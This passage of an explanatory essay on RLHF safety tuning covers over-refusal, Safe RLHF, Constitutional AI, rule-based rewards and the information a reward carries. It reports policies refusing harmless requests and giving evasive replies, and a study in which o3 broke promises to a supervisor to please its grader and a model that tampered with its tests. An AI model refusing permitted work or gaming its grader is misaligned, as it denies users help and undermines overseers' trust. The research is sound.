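Something similar happened when Mu and colleagues first ran PPO with human safety labels. The policy got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Labellers had rated four varied responses to each prompt, but their instructions did not say how often the responses to a harmless prompt should include a refusal as a bad example, and only a third of the harmless prompts had one. The reward model's training data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data that caused this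 made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's comparisons.

To correct this, the researchers replaced one response to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and trained again. The new policy no longer refused everything, but people who checked its responses found that it still declined about 15 per cent of harmless requests.

### Anthropic's evasive assistant

Bai and colleagues had run into the problem two years earlier. At one stage of their project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

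The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. During training, they scored the policy on held-out red-teaming and helpfulness prompts and compared its scores with those of responses that crowdworkers had judged. On red-teaming prompts, the policy's scores ended up at the upper extreme, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On helpfulness prompts, its scores were still in the ordinary range. Such a policy would be very difficult to red-team but not very helpful.

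They traced the problem partly to how they had collected the data. In red teaming, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses. This makes no difference for a single pair, because marking one response as worse also marks the other as better. But each pick also affected how the conversation continued, so red-teaming conversations got worse from turn to turn while helpfulness conversations got better.

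Suppose a user asks for help with a robbery, and the crowdworker picks the response that offers some advice. The next pair of responses then builds on that advice. The crowdworker can mark a detailed plan as worse than a vague one, but neither shows how to talk somebody out of a robbery. Beyond the first turn, the models therefore learned only what to avoid, and never what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. The procedure made sense for its purpose, since Bai and colleagues had chosen it to explore their models' weaknesses thoroughly.

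They wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to dissuade the user. More data of the same kind would not have produced one, because if a flat refusal counts as the least harmful response, a policy learns it quickly and then has almost nothing left to improve.

They used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which they describe as a partial remedy. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response to a harmful request. An early version of that task had produced many labelling errors, because crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour and reward harmless behaviour at the same time.

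*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a second Anthropic paper from the same year, gives another cause: crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. After one objectionable question, the assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. If that is right, reversing the question put to crowdworkers would not have been enough, because they would also have needed instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply.

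Helpfulness and harmlessness also compete within a single reward model. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models only on helpfulness or only on harm, the models did much worse than chance on the other kind of comparison. The conflict was much weaker in larger models. Giving the harm comparisons ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion.

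### Safe RLHF: two scores and a constraint

An alternative is to keep the judgements of helpfulness and harm separate until the policy is trained. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained the policy to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit.

Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer ranks highest for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks highest for harmlessness. Ranking the two separately made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

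**Two models.** The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harm rankings and the safety marks train a cost model $C$, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response marked unsafe and $-1$ for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Unlike the arbitrary zero of a reward model, a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, so developers can set a meaningful limit on the cost. The safety labels also cover pairs in which both responses are harmful, because both should then get a positive cost.

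**The constraint.** Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues thought this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The setting $d$ makes the limit stricter or looser.

PPO cannot handle a constraint directly, so training combines the reward $R$ and the cost $C$ into a single score, $R - \lambda C$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is a Lagrange multiplier. $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty for harm, and falls while the average is below it.

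Suppose a scam email has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −2. If each response's score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, the email scores higher at $\lambda = 0$, by 3 to 0.5, and the refusal scores higher at $\lambda = 1$, by 2.5 to 1. The two scores are equal at $\lambda = 0.625$.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, explain why adjusting $\lambda$ alone can be enough to keep expected cost within its limit. With a KL penalty and a fixed $\lambda$, the optimal policy has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with $R - \lambda C$ in place of the reward. They prove that the expected cost under this policy never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so if some value of $\lambda$ meets the limit, a simple search will find it. They run this search on a small set of prompts,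 then use the resulting score to choose among a frozen model's responses. At the optimum, $\lambda$ is the amount of helpfulness worth giving up for one unit less of harm.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an open model, and ran three rounds of training, each with new responses, labels, and reward and cost models, and another run of PPO. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the kinds of prompt that worked. On their test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.1 per cent for Alpaca-7B to 2.5 per cent for the final model. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

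Both the constraint and new data contributed to these gains. To test the multiplier separately, the researchers repeated the first round with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Large weights made the model more harmless but less helpful, and small weights did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4 still judged the results to be worse than those from the adjustable multiplier.

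The multiplier works against over-refusal because extra caution adds little reward once the average cost is within the limit. In the third round, the model already met that limit, and training mainly maintained its harmlessness while helpfulness improved. However, Dai and colleagues' main results measure helpfulness by preference, which can rise even if the model still refuses a fair number of requests needlessly.

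### What a limit on average cost permits

A low average can hide serious failures. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is still below zero, at −1, because the safe responses offset the harmful one. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Every Sample Counts* that models can meet an average constraint while violating it badly on rare or difficult inputs, so the failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly.

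A developer also has to estimate the average from a finite sample. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a safety test to Safe RLHF. The test runs after training, on data not used in training, and the procedure returns the candidate model only if it meets the safety constraint with high probability.

As a simplified example, suppose the costs of a model's responses average −0.1 on the held-out prompts, with a standard deviation of 2. With 400 prompts, the 95 per cent upper limit for the true average is about +0.06, so the model fails even though its measured average is below zero. With 2,000 prompts and the same average, the upper limit is −0.03, so the model passes.

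Such a test protects against an unlucky sample, but not against prompts unlike those in the test or errors in the cost model. In the second and third rounds of the original Safe RLHF, the cost models correctly classified only about 85 per cent of responses as safe or unsafe.

### Constitutional AI

Safe RLHF still needs people to judge harm in every round. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model make these judgements instead, guided by 16 short principles that they called a constitution. They aimed to use fewer human labels and to eliminate evasive answers.

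The first stage is supervised. A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-teaming prompt, usually in a harmful way. It then follows one written instruction to criticise its answer and another to rewrite it. In the paper's example, a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model names an app. Its criticism mentions privacy and the law, and its revision strongly advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The model repeats these two steps four times per prompt, with principles drawn at random, and a pretrained model is then trained on the revisions. The revisions provide examples of replies that engage with a harmful request and decline it, which the earlier red-teaming data lacked.

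In the second stage, the new model generates two responses to each red-teaming prompt. A separate feedback model chooses between them according to a principle, such as preferring the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. These choices, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

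When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it assigned its choice a probability near 100 per cent, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent gave better results. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference of 60 per cent corresponds to a score gap of only $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$, whereas 99 per cent corresponds to 4.6. The limit therefore kept the reward model from learning large differences in harm.

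The method used 182,831 comparisons of harm, all labelled by a model. It still needed 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and people had written 42,496 of the red-teaming prompts.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, while the human labels used for the older method were collected without that instruction. New human labels collected with it might have closed part of the gap.

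Bai, Kadavath and colleagues report from reading samples that the model was "virtually never evasive". They also found that too much training made policies overly harsh, or led them to give stock reassurance, telling users who had asked something offensive that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage over-reaction seemed to help.

### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the feedback model to decide what harm is. Mu and colleagues wanted tighter control, so they broke OpenAI's policy into simple statements that a model can mark as true or false, for example that a response contains an apology, that it refuses, or that it criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The safety reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities,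 added to the score of a reward model trained on helpfulness alone:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a scam email 3 and a refusal 1. If the weights are +2 for refusing, −1 for judging the user and −3 for complying, the totals are 3 for a plain refusal, 2 for a refusal that judges the user and 0 for the email. Different weights apply to requests that the language model should answer, so that a refusal loses points.

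The researchers fitted the weights instead of choosing them. For each prompt, a model wrote four responses of known quality, for instance one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one harmful answer. The researchers then adjusted the weights to give each better response a total reward at least one point higher than any worse one. With only about 20 weights for each kind of response, the fitting took minutes on a laptop.

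PPO uses the total directly, so the rules do not pass through a dataset of comparisons, where an imbalance such as the missing refusals could distort them. If the policy refuses a harmless request during training, the rules penalise that refusal at once.

Researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to refine the grader's instructions. They needed no human comparisons of harm, though the helpfulness model relied on ordinary human feedback. The table shows the results for their largest policies. For the first two columns, members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. For the last column, an automatic judge assessed responses to 790 prompts from real chatbot conversations that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe.

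| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | Flagged prompts: responses without disallowed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rules nearly eliminated over-refusal but made the policy less safe. The loss of safety looks small in the first column because most of the prompts behind it were harmless. On the flagged prompts, the policy trained with rules gave disallowed content 4.0 per cent of the time, against 0.2 per cent for the one trained with human labels. With two other automatic judges, the rates were 4.1 against 1.0 per cent and 4.8 against 1.2 per cent. The harmful-output rate was therefore between four and about twenty times as high with rules, depending on the judge.

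This may reflect the choice of weights more than a weakness of rules. On a smaller policy, large weights set by hand gave about the same safety as human labels, with much less over-refusal.

The smallest grader was right about only 44 per cent of the statements and the largest about 94 per cent. The policy's safety was roughly the same whichever grader trained it, but it refused fewer harmless requests when the grader was larger. With a weak grader, the policy mainly learned to refuse, which is easy for a grader to teach and for a policy to learn.

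### Training on written policies

Rule-based rewards still start by assigning each request to a category, and many requests do not fit a single category. Someone who asks which household chemicals react dangerously may want to clean a bathroom safely or to hurt somebody. If the only options are to refuse or comply, the choice depends on a guess about intent. An answer that names the combinations to avoid but leaves out quantities and methods is reasonable in either case.

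OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) therefore bases the safety judgement on the model's output instead of the user's intent. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to reason over written safety policies. The reward in reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and credits helpfulness, including indirect help such as pointing the user to a safe alternative. A partial answer can thus receive a higher reward than either a refusal or full compliance. Because the penalty is smaller for a slip than for a detailed set of dangerous instructions, training also encourages the model's remaining failures to be milder.

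The researchers tested the approach in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which used it, with the earlier o3. They report better safety on requests that could serve good or bad ends, less severe failures and substantially more helpfulness. The approach did better than refusal training in both human and automated evaluations. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence for the training method. People still took part as evaluators, and the policies had to be detailed enough to guide a model's reasoning.

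*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives, after findings that safety built on refusals can be shallow and brittle. Its own method is more conservative: it keeps the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers, but adjusts the model's internal activations during use so that a refusal comes with an explanation and a constructive suggestion. This is close to the hostage negotiator that Anthropic's researchers wanted in 2022.

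### When the judge is wrong

Replacing human labels with a model's makes labels cheap, but it also changes the kind of error they contain. A large dataset averages out much of the random disagreement between human labellers. If a single model scores some type of response wrongly, it will do so every time, and collecting more labels from it won't remove the error. PPO then makes the overrated responses more common, as in other cases of over-optimisation.

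Human labels can share a bias too. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some labellers preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on human choices scored a confident, well-written account of the Electoral College, with false figures supposedly found through Google, much higher than an admission of ignorance. But automated judges make it possible to build an entire safety reward on one model's biases. The risk is greater when the same judge also evaluates the result. Mu and colleagues reused the grader's statements from training in their automatic safety tests, so they added separate judges and human checks.

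A policy might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and produce that, instead of learning that scam emails are harmful. The two kinds of policy behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, who work at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The second copy's documents swap these preferences.

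The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model acting on those preferences, so imitation cannot explain the results. They also give the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences, because in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it.

Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise, or break it to finish the work. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of o3, both from a reinforcement-learning run for capability, with no safety training.

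| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model looks more honest than the early one if it believes the grader rewards honesty, but far less honest if it believes the opposite. In some transcripts, it recalled the leadership's demand for honesty, reasoned about how the grader would score it, and broke the promise.

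A second experiment used neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. As training progressed, the models sided more often with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, which counts against the explanation that later versions simply absorb documents better. Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to tamper with its tests shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

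The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The graders scored code and honesty, not harmful content. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. It is therefore unclear whether PPO against a harm judge has the same effect, though there is some reason to expect it, since predicting the grader is a good strategy under almost any reward.

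If a policy does learn to predict its grader during safety tuning, the usual repair may fail. Developers normally respond to a bad habit by adding prompts on which the habit scores badly. A policy that predicts its grader correctly will score well on those prompts too, leaving training nothing to correct.

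## How much a model learns from one scored response

PPO usually receives one number for a whole rollout, whether the judgement comes from people, a model or a set of rules. Several researchers have argued that a model therefore learns far less from each response in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. They were mainly considering mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and the score is pass or fail. The argument needs some changes before it applies to safety tuning.

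### Counting bits

An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information when it happens. A fair coin toss therefore carries 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10.

In supervised training, the text supplies the correct token at every position. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a trained model can usually predict roughly what comes next, so each token gives it less new information than that. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives about 1 bit per token for typical datasets. At 1 bit per token, a demonstrated refusal of 100 tokens carries about 100 bits.

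In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes the response itself and then learns only its score. Schulman explains why nothing else in the rollout counts. The program can compute the factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ from the policy and the sampled response without knowing what the reward function favours, so anything new about the reward has to come through the advantage that scales it. Multiplying one number by a vector with billions of entries changes billions of parameters, but it adds no information about what earns a high score. In symbols,

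$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

The left-hand side is the information that the update $G$ gives about the reward function $R$, beyond what earlier training has already revealed. $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage $A$, meaning the average number of bits it carries. For a pass/fail score and a policy that fails with probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}$$

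| Failure rate | Most information per rollout | Rollouts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 bit | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 bit | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bit | 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 bit | 680 |

Successful safety tuning moves a policy down this table, so the model can learn less from each further rollout. When the failure rate falls from 1 per cent to 1 in 10,000, the upper limit on the information in each rollout falls by a factor of about 55. The actual amount may be lower still. For example, if the policy always answers a prompt with the same stock refusal, a fixed reward model always gives it the same score, and every copy after the first adds no information.

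The averages also don't show how unevenly the information is spread across responses. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, each safe response carries about 0.00014 bit and each failure carries 13.3, so in 10,000 rollouts with one failure, that failure supplies about nine tenths of the information. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) reproduces a similar argument from Rishabh Agarwal, who replied to Schulman that a score confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the model more than one confirming a common solution.

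The average is still low, because the policy has to generate all the uninformative rollouts to find the informative one. If an expert supplies the example instead, the policy doesn't have to search for it, and the example carries its full $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, according to the same post. Similarly, a developer who gets a rare failure from a user's report can add it to the comparisons without first generating 10,000 rollouts.

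Ord's best-known figure is for a model that writes a million tokens before finding out whether it succeeded. The model gets at most one bit of information, which he puts on the order of a millionth of what pretraining yields from the same amount of computation. This figure applies to long programming tasks, not to dialogue. By the same calculation, pretraining yields about 900 times as much information as a single score on a 300-token reply. Ord also warns that a model may not absorb all the available information, and that much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is of little use.

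### Bits of human judgement

A reward model's graded score can carry more than one bit. Ord notes that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. A graded score also stays informative when failures are rare, because it separates better refusals from worse ones. That helps the policy refuse well but gives it little information about the remaining failures.

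More importantly, the score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons between responses, rather than directly from people. However many rollouts a policy trains on, it can learn no more about people's preferences than those comparisons contained, plus what the models had already learned from pretraining and demonstrations.

Nine responses can be put in $9! = 362{,}880$ orders, so a ranking of nine carries at most $\log_2 362{,}880$, or about 18.5 bits. That averages about half a bit for each of its 36 pairwise comparisons, because many of them follow from the others. A ranking of four carries at most 4.6 bits. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,207 prompts, so the upper limit on the total is between 150,000 and 610,000 bits, depending on the length of the rankings, or less than 80 kilobytes.

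Disagreement between labellers lowers these figures. If each labeller is right about 84 per cent of the time, as 73 per cent agreement would imply, and either response is equally likely to be the better one, a single comparison carries

$$1 - H(0.84) \approx 0.36 \text{ bit}$$

Bai and colleagues found 63 per cent agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. At that level, the same formula gives about 0.2 bit per comparison, so their 44,000 red-teaming comparisons would contain roughly 9,000 bits, or about one kilobyte.

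This estimate is only illustrative. It assumes that one response in each pair is objectively better, that every pair is equally hard and that labellers err independently, none of which is quite true. The order of magnitude is probably still about right. A kilobyte is about half a page of text, and a developer's written policy on harmful requests is usually much longer.

### Why a few bits can be enough

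It is puzzling that reinforcement learning works so well on language models if it receives so little information. The usual explanation is that the model has already learned the behaviour in pretraining, so reinforcement learning only has to select it.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that solved 76 per cent of a set of school-level word problems, and trained only 13 numbers, which adjust the whole network through fixed random matrices. These numbers take up 26 bytes, so whatever the model learned from training them fits into 208 bits. The model reached 91 per cent with GRPO but only 83 with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 trainable numbers, the scores were 95 and 84.

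Morris and colleagues think that supervised training needs more capacity because a demonstration does not indicate which of its features matter, so the model has to learn a solution's phrasing and layout along with its method. A score depends only on the features that affect success, and the effect of the other features on training averages out as the policy generates more responses. On this view, a reward supplies far fewer bits than a demonstration, but nearly all of them concern the task.

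The result is limited to mathematics, the only subject the researchers tested. They suggest that the model may already have been able to solve the problems and mostly needed a change of style, such as longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models of the same size, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

The reply fits some parts of safety tuning better than others. A pretrained model has been trained on a lot of text about fraud and can already write a polite refusal, so a few hundred bits might be enough to teach it to refuse requests for help with fraud. They would not be enough to teach it a particular developer's rules on, say, which questions about household chemicals to answer and in how much detail, because those rules had not been written when the model was pretrained. This would help explain why blanket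 refusal is so much easier to teach than good judgement.

### Testing the limit

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured where the limit takes effect. They trained the same small adapter, a set of extra parameters added to a frozen model, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. They planted secrets among the training questions that the model could not have known or worked out, such as a random two-digit code for an invented user. Each two-digit code contains 6.6 bits of information.

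Supervised training stored 92 per cent of the bits in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none. A code that appeared 64 times in the training set gave GRPO 1,536 attempts at guessing it, and between 0 and 10 of them were correct. Each correct guess made the code slightly more probable, but never enough for it to count as stored. GRPO never guessed any of the eight-digit codes that the researchers also planted.

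On three-digit addition, which the model already answered correctly 77 per cent of the time, the two methods ended at about the same accuracy. GRPO also memorised some of its training examples, about 57 bits compared with 193 for supervised training. The model produced those answers often, and rewarding a response reinforces all of its text. The researchers conclude that the one-bit limit restricts what GRPO can learn about answers the policy does not produce, but does not stop it from reinforcing answers the policy does produce.

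The same should hold for a good response that a policy hardly ever writes. If the policy either complies with or flatly refuses every harmful request, a reward for patient explanation has almost no examples to reinforce, however well the developers have designed it. Demonstrations can supply those examples directly, which is a reason to train on them before reinforcement learning.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* shows the limit in a simpler experiment, in which a small untrained network had to memorise one number between 1 and $N$. When the network was trained on the number itself, it took 2 episodes whatever the value of $N$. With only a pass/fail score, it took 19 episodes for $N = 10$, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500. This is roughly what the entropy formula predicts, since the score on a first guess among 500 numbers carries only about 0.02 bit. A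 version with a language model failed, with only 3 of 120 runs converging, so the clear result applies only to the untrained network, which is the case less like safety tuning.

### Spreading one score over many tokens

A score also does not show which part of the response caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose the policy answers the request for a scam email with two sentences of refusal, then writes the email anyway as an example of what to watch out for. The response gets a low score, which RLOO and GRPO apply equally to every token, so the update discourages the refusal as well as the email.

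Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, works out how the length of a response affects the noise in its gradient. The gradient is the response's score multiplied by a sum with one term per token. The variance of that sum includes the variance of each term and the covariance of every pair of terms, so a 300-token response has 300 variances and 44,850 covariances. In the worst case, where the terms all tend to vary together, the variance of the gradient therefore grows with the square of the length. More rollouts can overcome this noise. Many high-scoring responses also open with a refusal, and over a large enough batch these outweigh the few in which a scam email follows the refusal.

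When a response contains both a refusal and a harmful email, PPO's value model should reduce the number of rollouts needed by attributing credit to the refusal and the penalty to the email. However, it learns about harm only from the scores of earlier rollouts, so it can help interpret a new score but does not add information to it.

In practice, PPO's value models seem to be poor at estimating how promising a response is partway through. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that they performed poorly on mathematical reasoning. Its method instead generates several continuations from points within a response and uses their results to make that estimate. This consistently beat ordinary PPO. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) identifies a more specific fault, which it calls value flattening, in which the value model can tell one response from another but misses how the prospects change within a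 single response. A value model with that fault is useful only as a baseline, which RLOO and GRPO obtain without a value model.

Some researchers want to improve value models instead of dropping them. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a more accurate kind. *Le Critique* (2026) reports better training with improved value estimates, but acknowledges that methods without a value model often do better when the value model fits poorly. The gains so far are on reasoning tasks. Better credit assignment might also help safety tuning, because harmful content is often in one identifiable part of a response, but none of these papers provides evidence of this.

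### Denser feedback

The most direct way to learn more from each rollout is to give it more than one score, but it is hard to find a source for the extra scores. Jang points out that helpfulness is usually a property of the whole answer, and that rewards for single tokens tend to be wrong. The same is often true of harm, since a list of chemicals may be a safety warning or part of a recipe depending on the sentences around it.

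A second model can supply a score for every token if it already behaves as the developers want. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a student model generates the responses and a teacher model grades each token by how probable it would have found that token at that point:

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

In one example, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher's grades penalised the words that began the mistaken reasoning, but not the final answer, which was predictable by then. PPO's value model is meant to provide this kind of credit assignment.

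Distillation can greatly reduce the training a model needs. The researchers trained a model on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning, which took 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the same level in fewer than 10 steps, with between a fiftieth and a hundredth of the compute. This comparison leaves out the teacher's own training, which used one score per response. Distillation passes on what the teacher has learned, including its mistakes, and can make the student safer than the teacher only by accident.

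PPO for language models already includes a dense signal of this form, the KL penalty. The Thinking Machines researchers note that a program with such a penalty can be turned into a distillation program by changing the reference model. In safety tuning, the penalty pulls the policy back towards its old behaviour, and only the single score at the end carries information about harm.

An earlier version of a model can also be a useful teacher for distillation. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with ordinary chat, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85 to 79 per cent. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised the score to 83 per cent, and the model kept its new knowledge. Developers might be able to restore lost safety behaviour in the same way, though this experiment did not test that.

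More feedback does not always produce a better model. In a Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), Gernitis trained a small model on mathematics using GRPO with three kinds of reward. Before training, the model solved 37.5 per cent of the test problems.

| Reward | Scores per response | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | One | 52% |
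| Plausibility of each reasoning step, judged by a model | One per step | 48% at best, then 0% |
| Agreement with a larger teacher model | One per token | 43% |

The sparsest reward, which was the only one that depended on the right answer, did best. Under the step-by-step reward, the policy could earn more by writing more steps, and eventually it filled its whole allowance with reasoning and never answered. The small network that had to memorise a number had a similar problem. When its reward depended on how close each guess was, it took 7,004 episodes to learn a number between 1 and 10, and it did not learn at all with larger ranges.

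Each run in Gernitis's project lasted only 100 steps, and the test had only 100 problems, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. But the collapse occurred in every run with step-by-step rewards, and safety rewards could fail in the same way. For example, a reward for each cautious sentence could produce responses that contain only warnings.

Developers could also keep more of the detail they already have. The grader in OpenAI's rule-based rewards judges each feature of a response separately, but PPO receives only the weighted sum. Two responses with different faults can get the same total, so the score doesn't show which fault to correct.

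### What a different algorithm would change

Most of the argument also applies to PPO's successors. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO also multiply a gradient by a number computed from scores, so they have the same limit on information per response. Generating several responses to one prompt does not raise that limit. *sft v rl* proves that when only one answer is correct, $K$ pass/fail rollouts together carry at most $\log_2(K+1)$ bits, or 2.3 bits for a group of four. This tighter bound does not apply to safety, because a harmful request can have many acceptable responses, but four pass/fail rollouts still carry at most four bits. Any method that learns from pass/fail scores on the model's own responses also gets less information from them when failures are rare.

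Schulman writes that his claim of one bit per episode "may only apply narrowly to policy gradient algorithms", because a method that also learned to predict its environment could gain more from the same episode. Plain DPO generates no rollouts, so the limit per rollout does not apply to it. But it learns from the same comparisons as a reward model, so the calculation of 0.36 bit per comparison still holds.

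Credit assignment is the one area where PPO was designed to do better than the methods that have replaced it, though its value model often does this poorly. PPO's main disadvantage is that it discards each batch after a few passes. When failures are rare, a handful of rollouts contain nearly all the information, and PPO discards them along with thousands that add almost nothing. A method that stored the failures could train on them again.

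## Harmful outputs too rare for training to sample

Some prompts draw a harmful response from a model only once in thousands or millions of attempts. PPO can learn directly from such a response only if the policy produces it during training, which may never happen. The model will probably still produce it once deployed. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a deployed model may answer billions of queries. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 harmful responses daily.

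### How many failures a training run contains

If the policy had failed once in 10,000 attempts throughout InstructGPT's 256,000 rollouts, the run would have contained about 26 failures. At one in a million, the expected number is 0.256, and the chance of seeing even one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{256{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.256} \approx 0.23$$

About three in four such runs would finish without an example. Having a 95 per cent chance of seeing one would take about 3 million rollouts.

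The 26 failures in the easier case would also be thinly spread, with only about one batch of 512 rollouts in every 20 containing a failure. Each prompt gets about eight rollouts, so even a prompt that draws a harmful response 1 per cent of the time has only an 8 per cent chance of producing one in those rollouts.

A run without failures is weak evidence of safety. If none of 256,000 rollouts fails, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 1 in 85,000.

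### Why progress slows as failures become rare

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a safe one and a harmful one that scores $g$ points lower. The policy gives the harmful one with probability $p = 1/(1+e^z)$, so training should raise the parameter $z$. The expected reward is the safe response's score minus $gp$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = g\,p(1-p)$$

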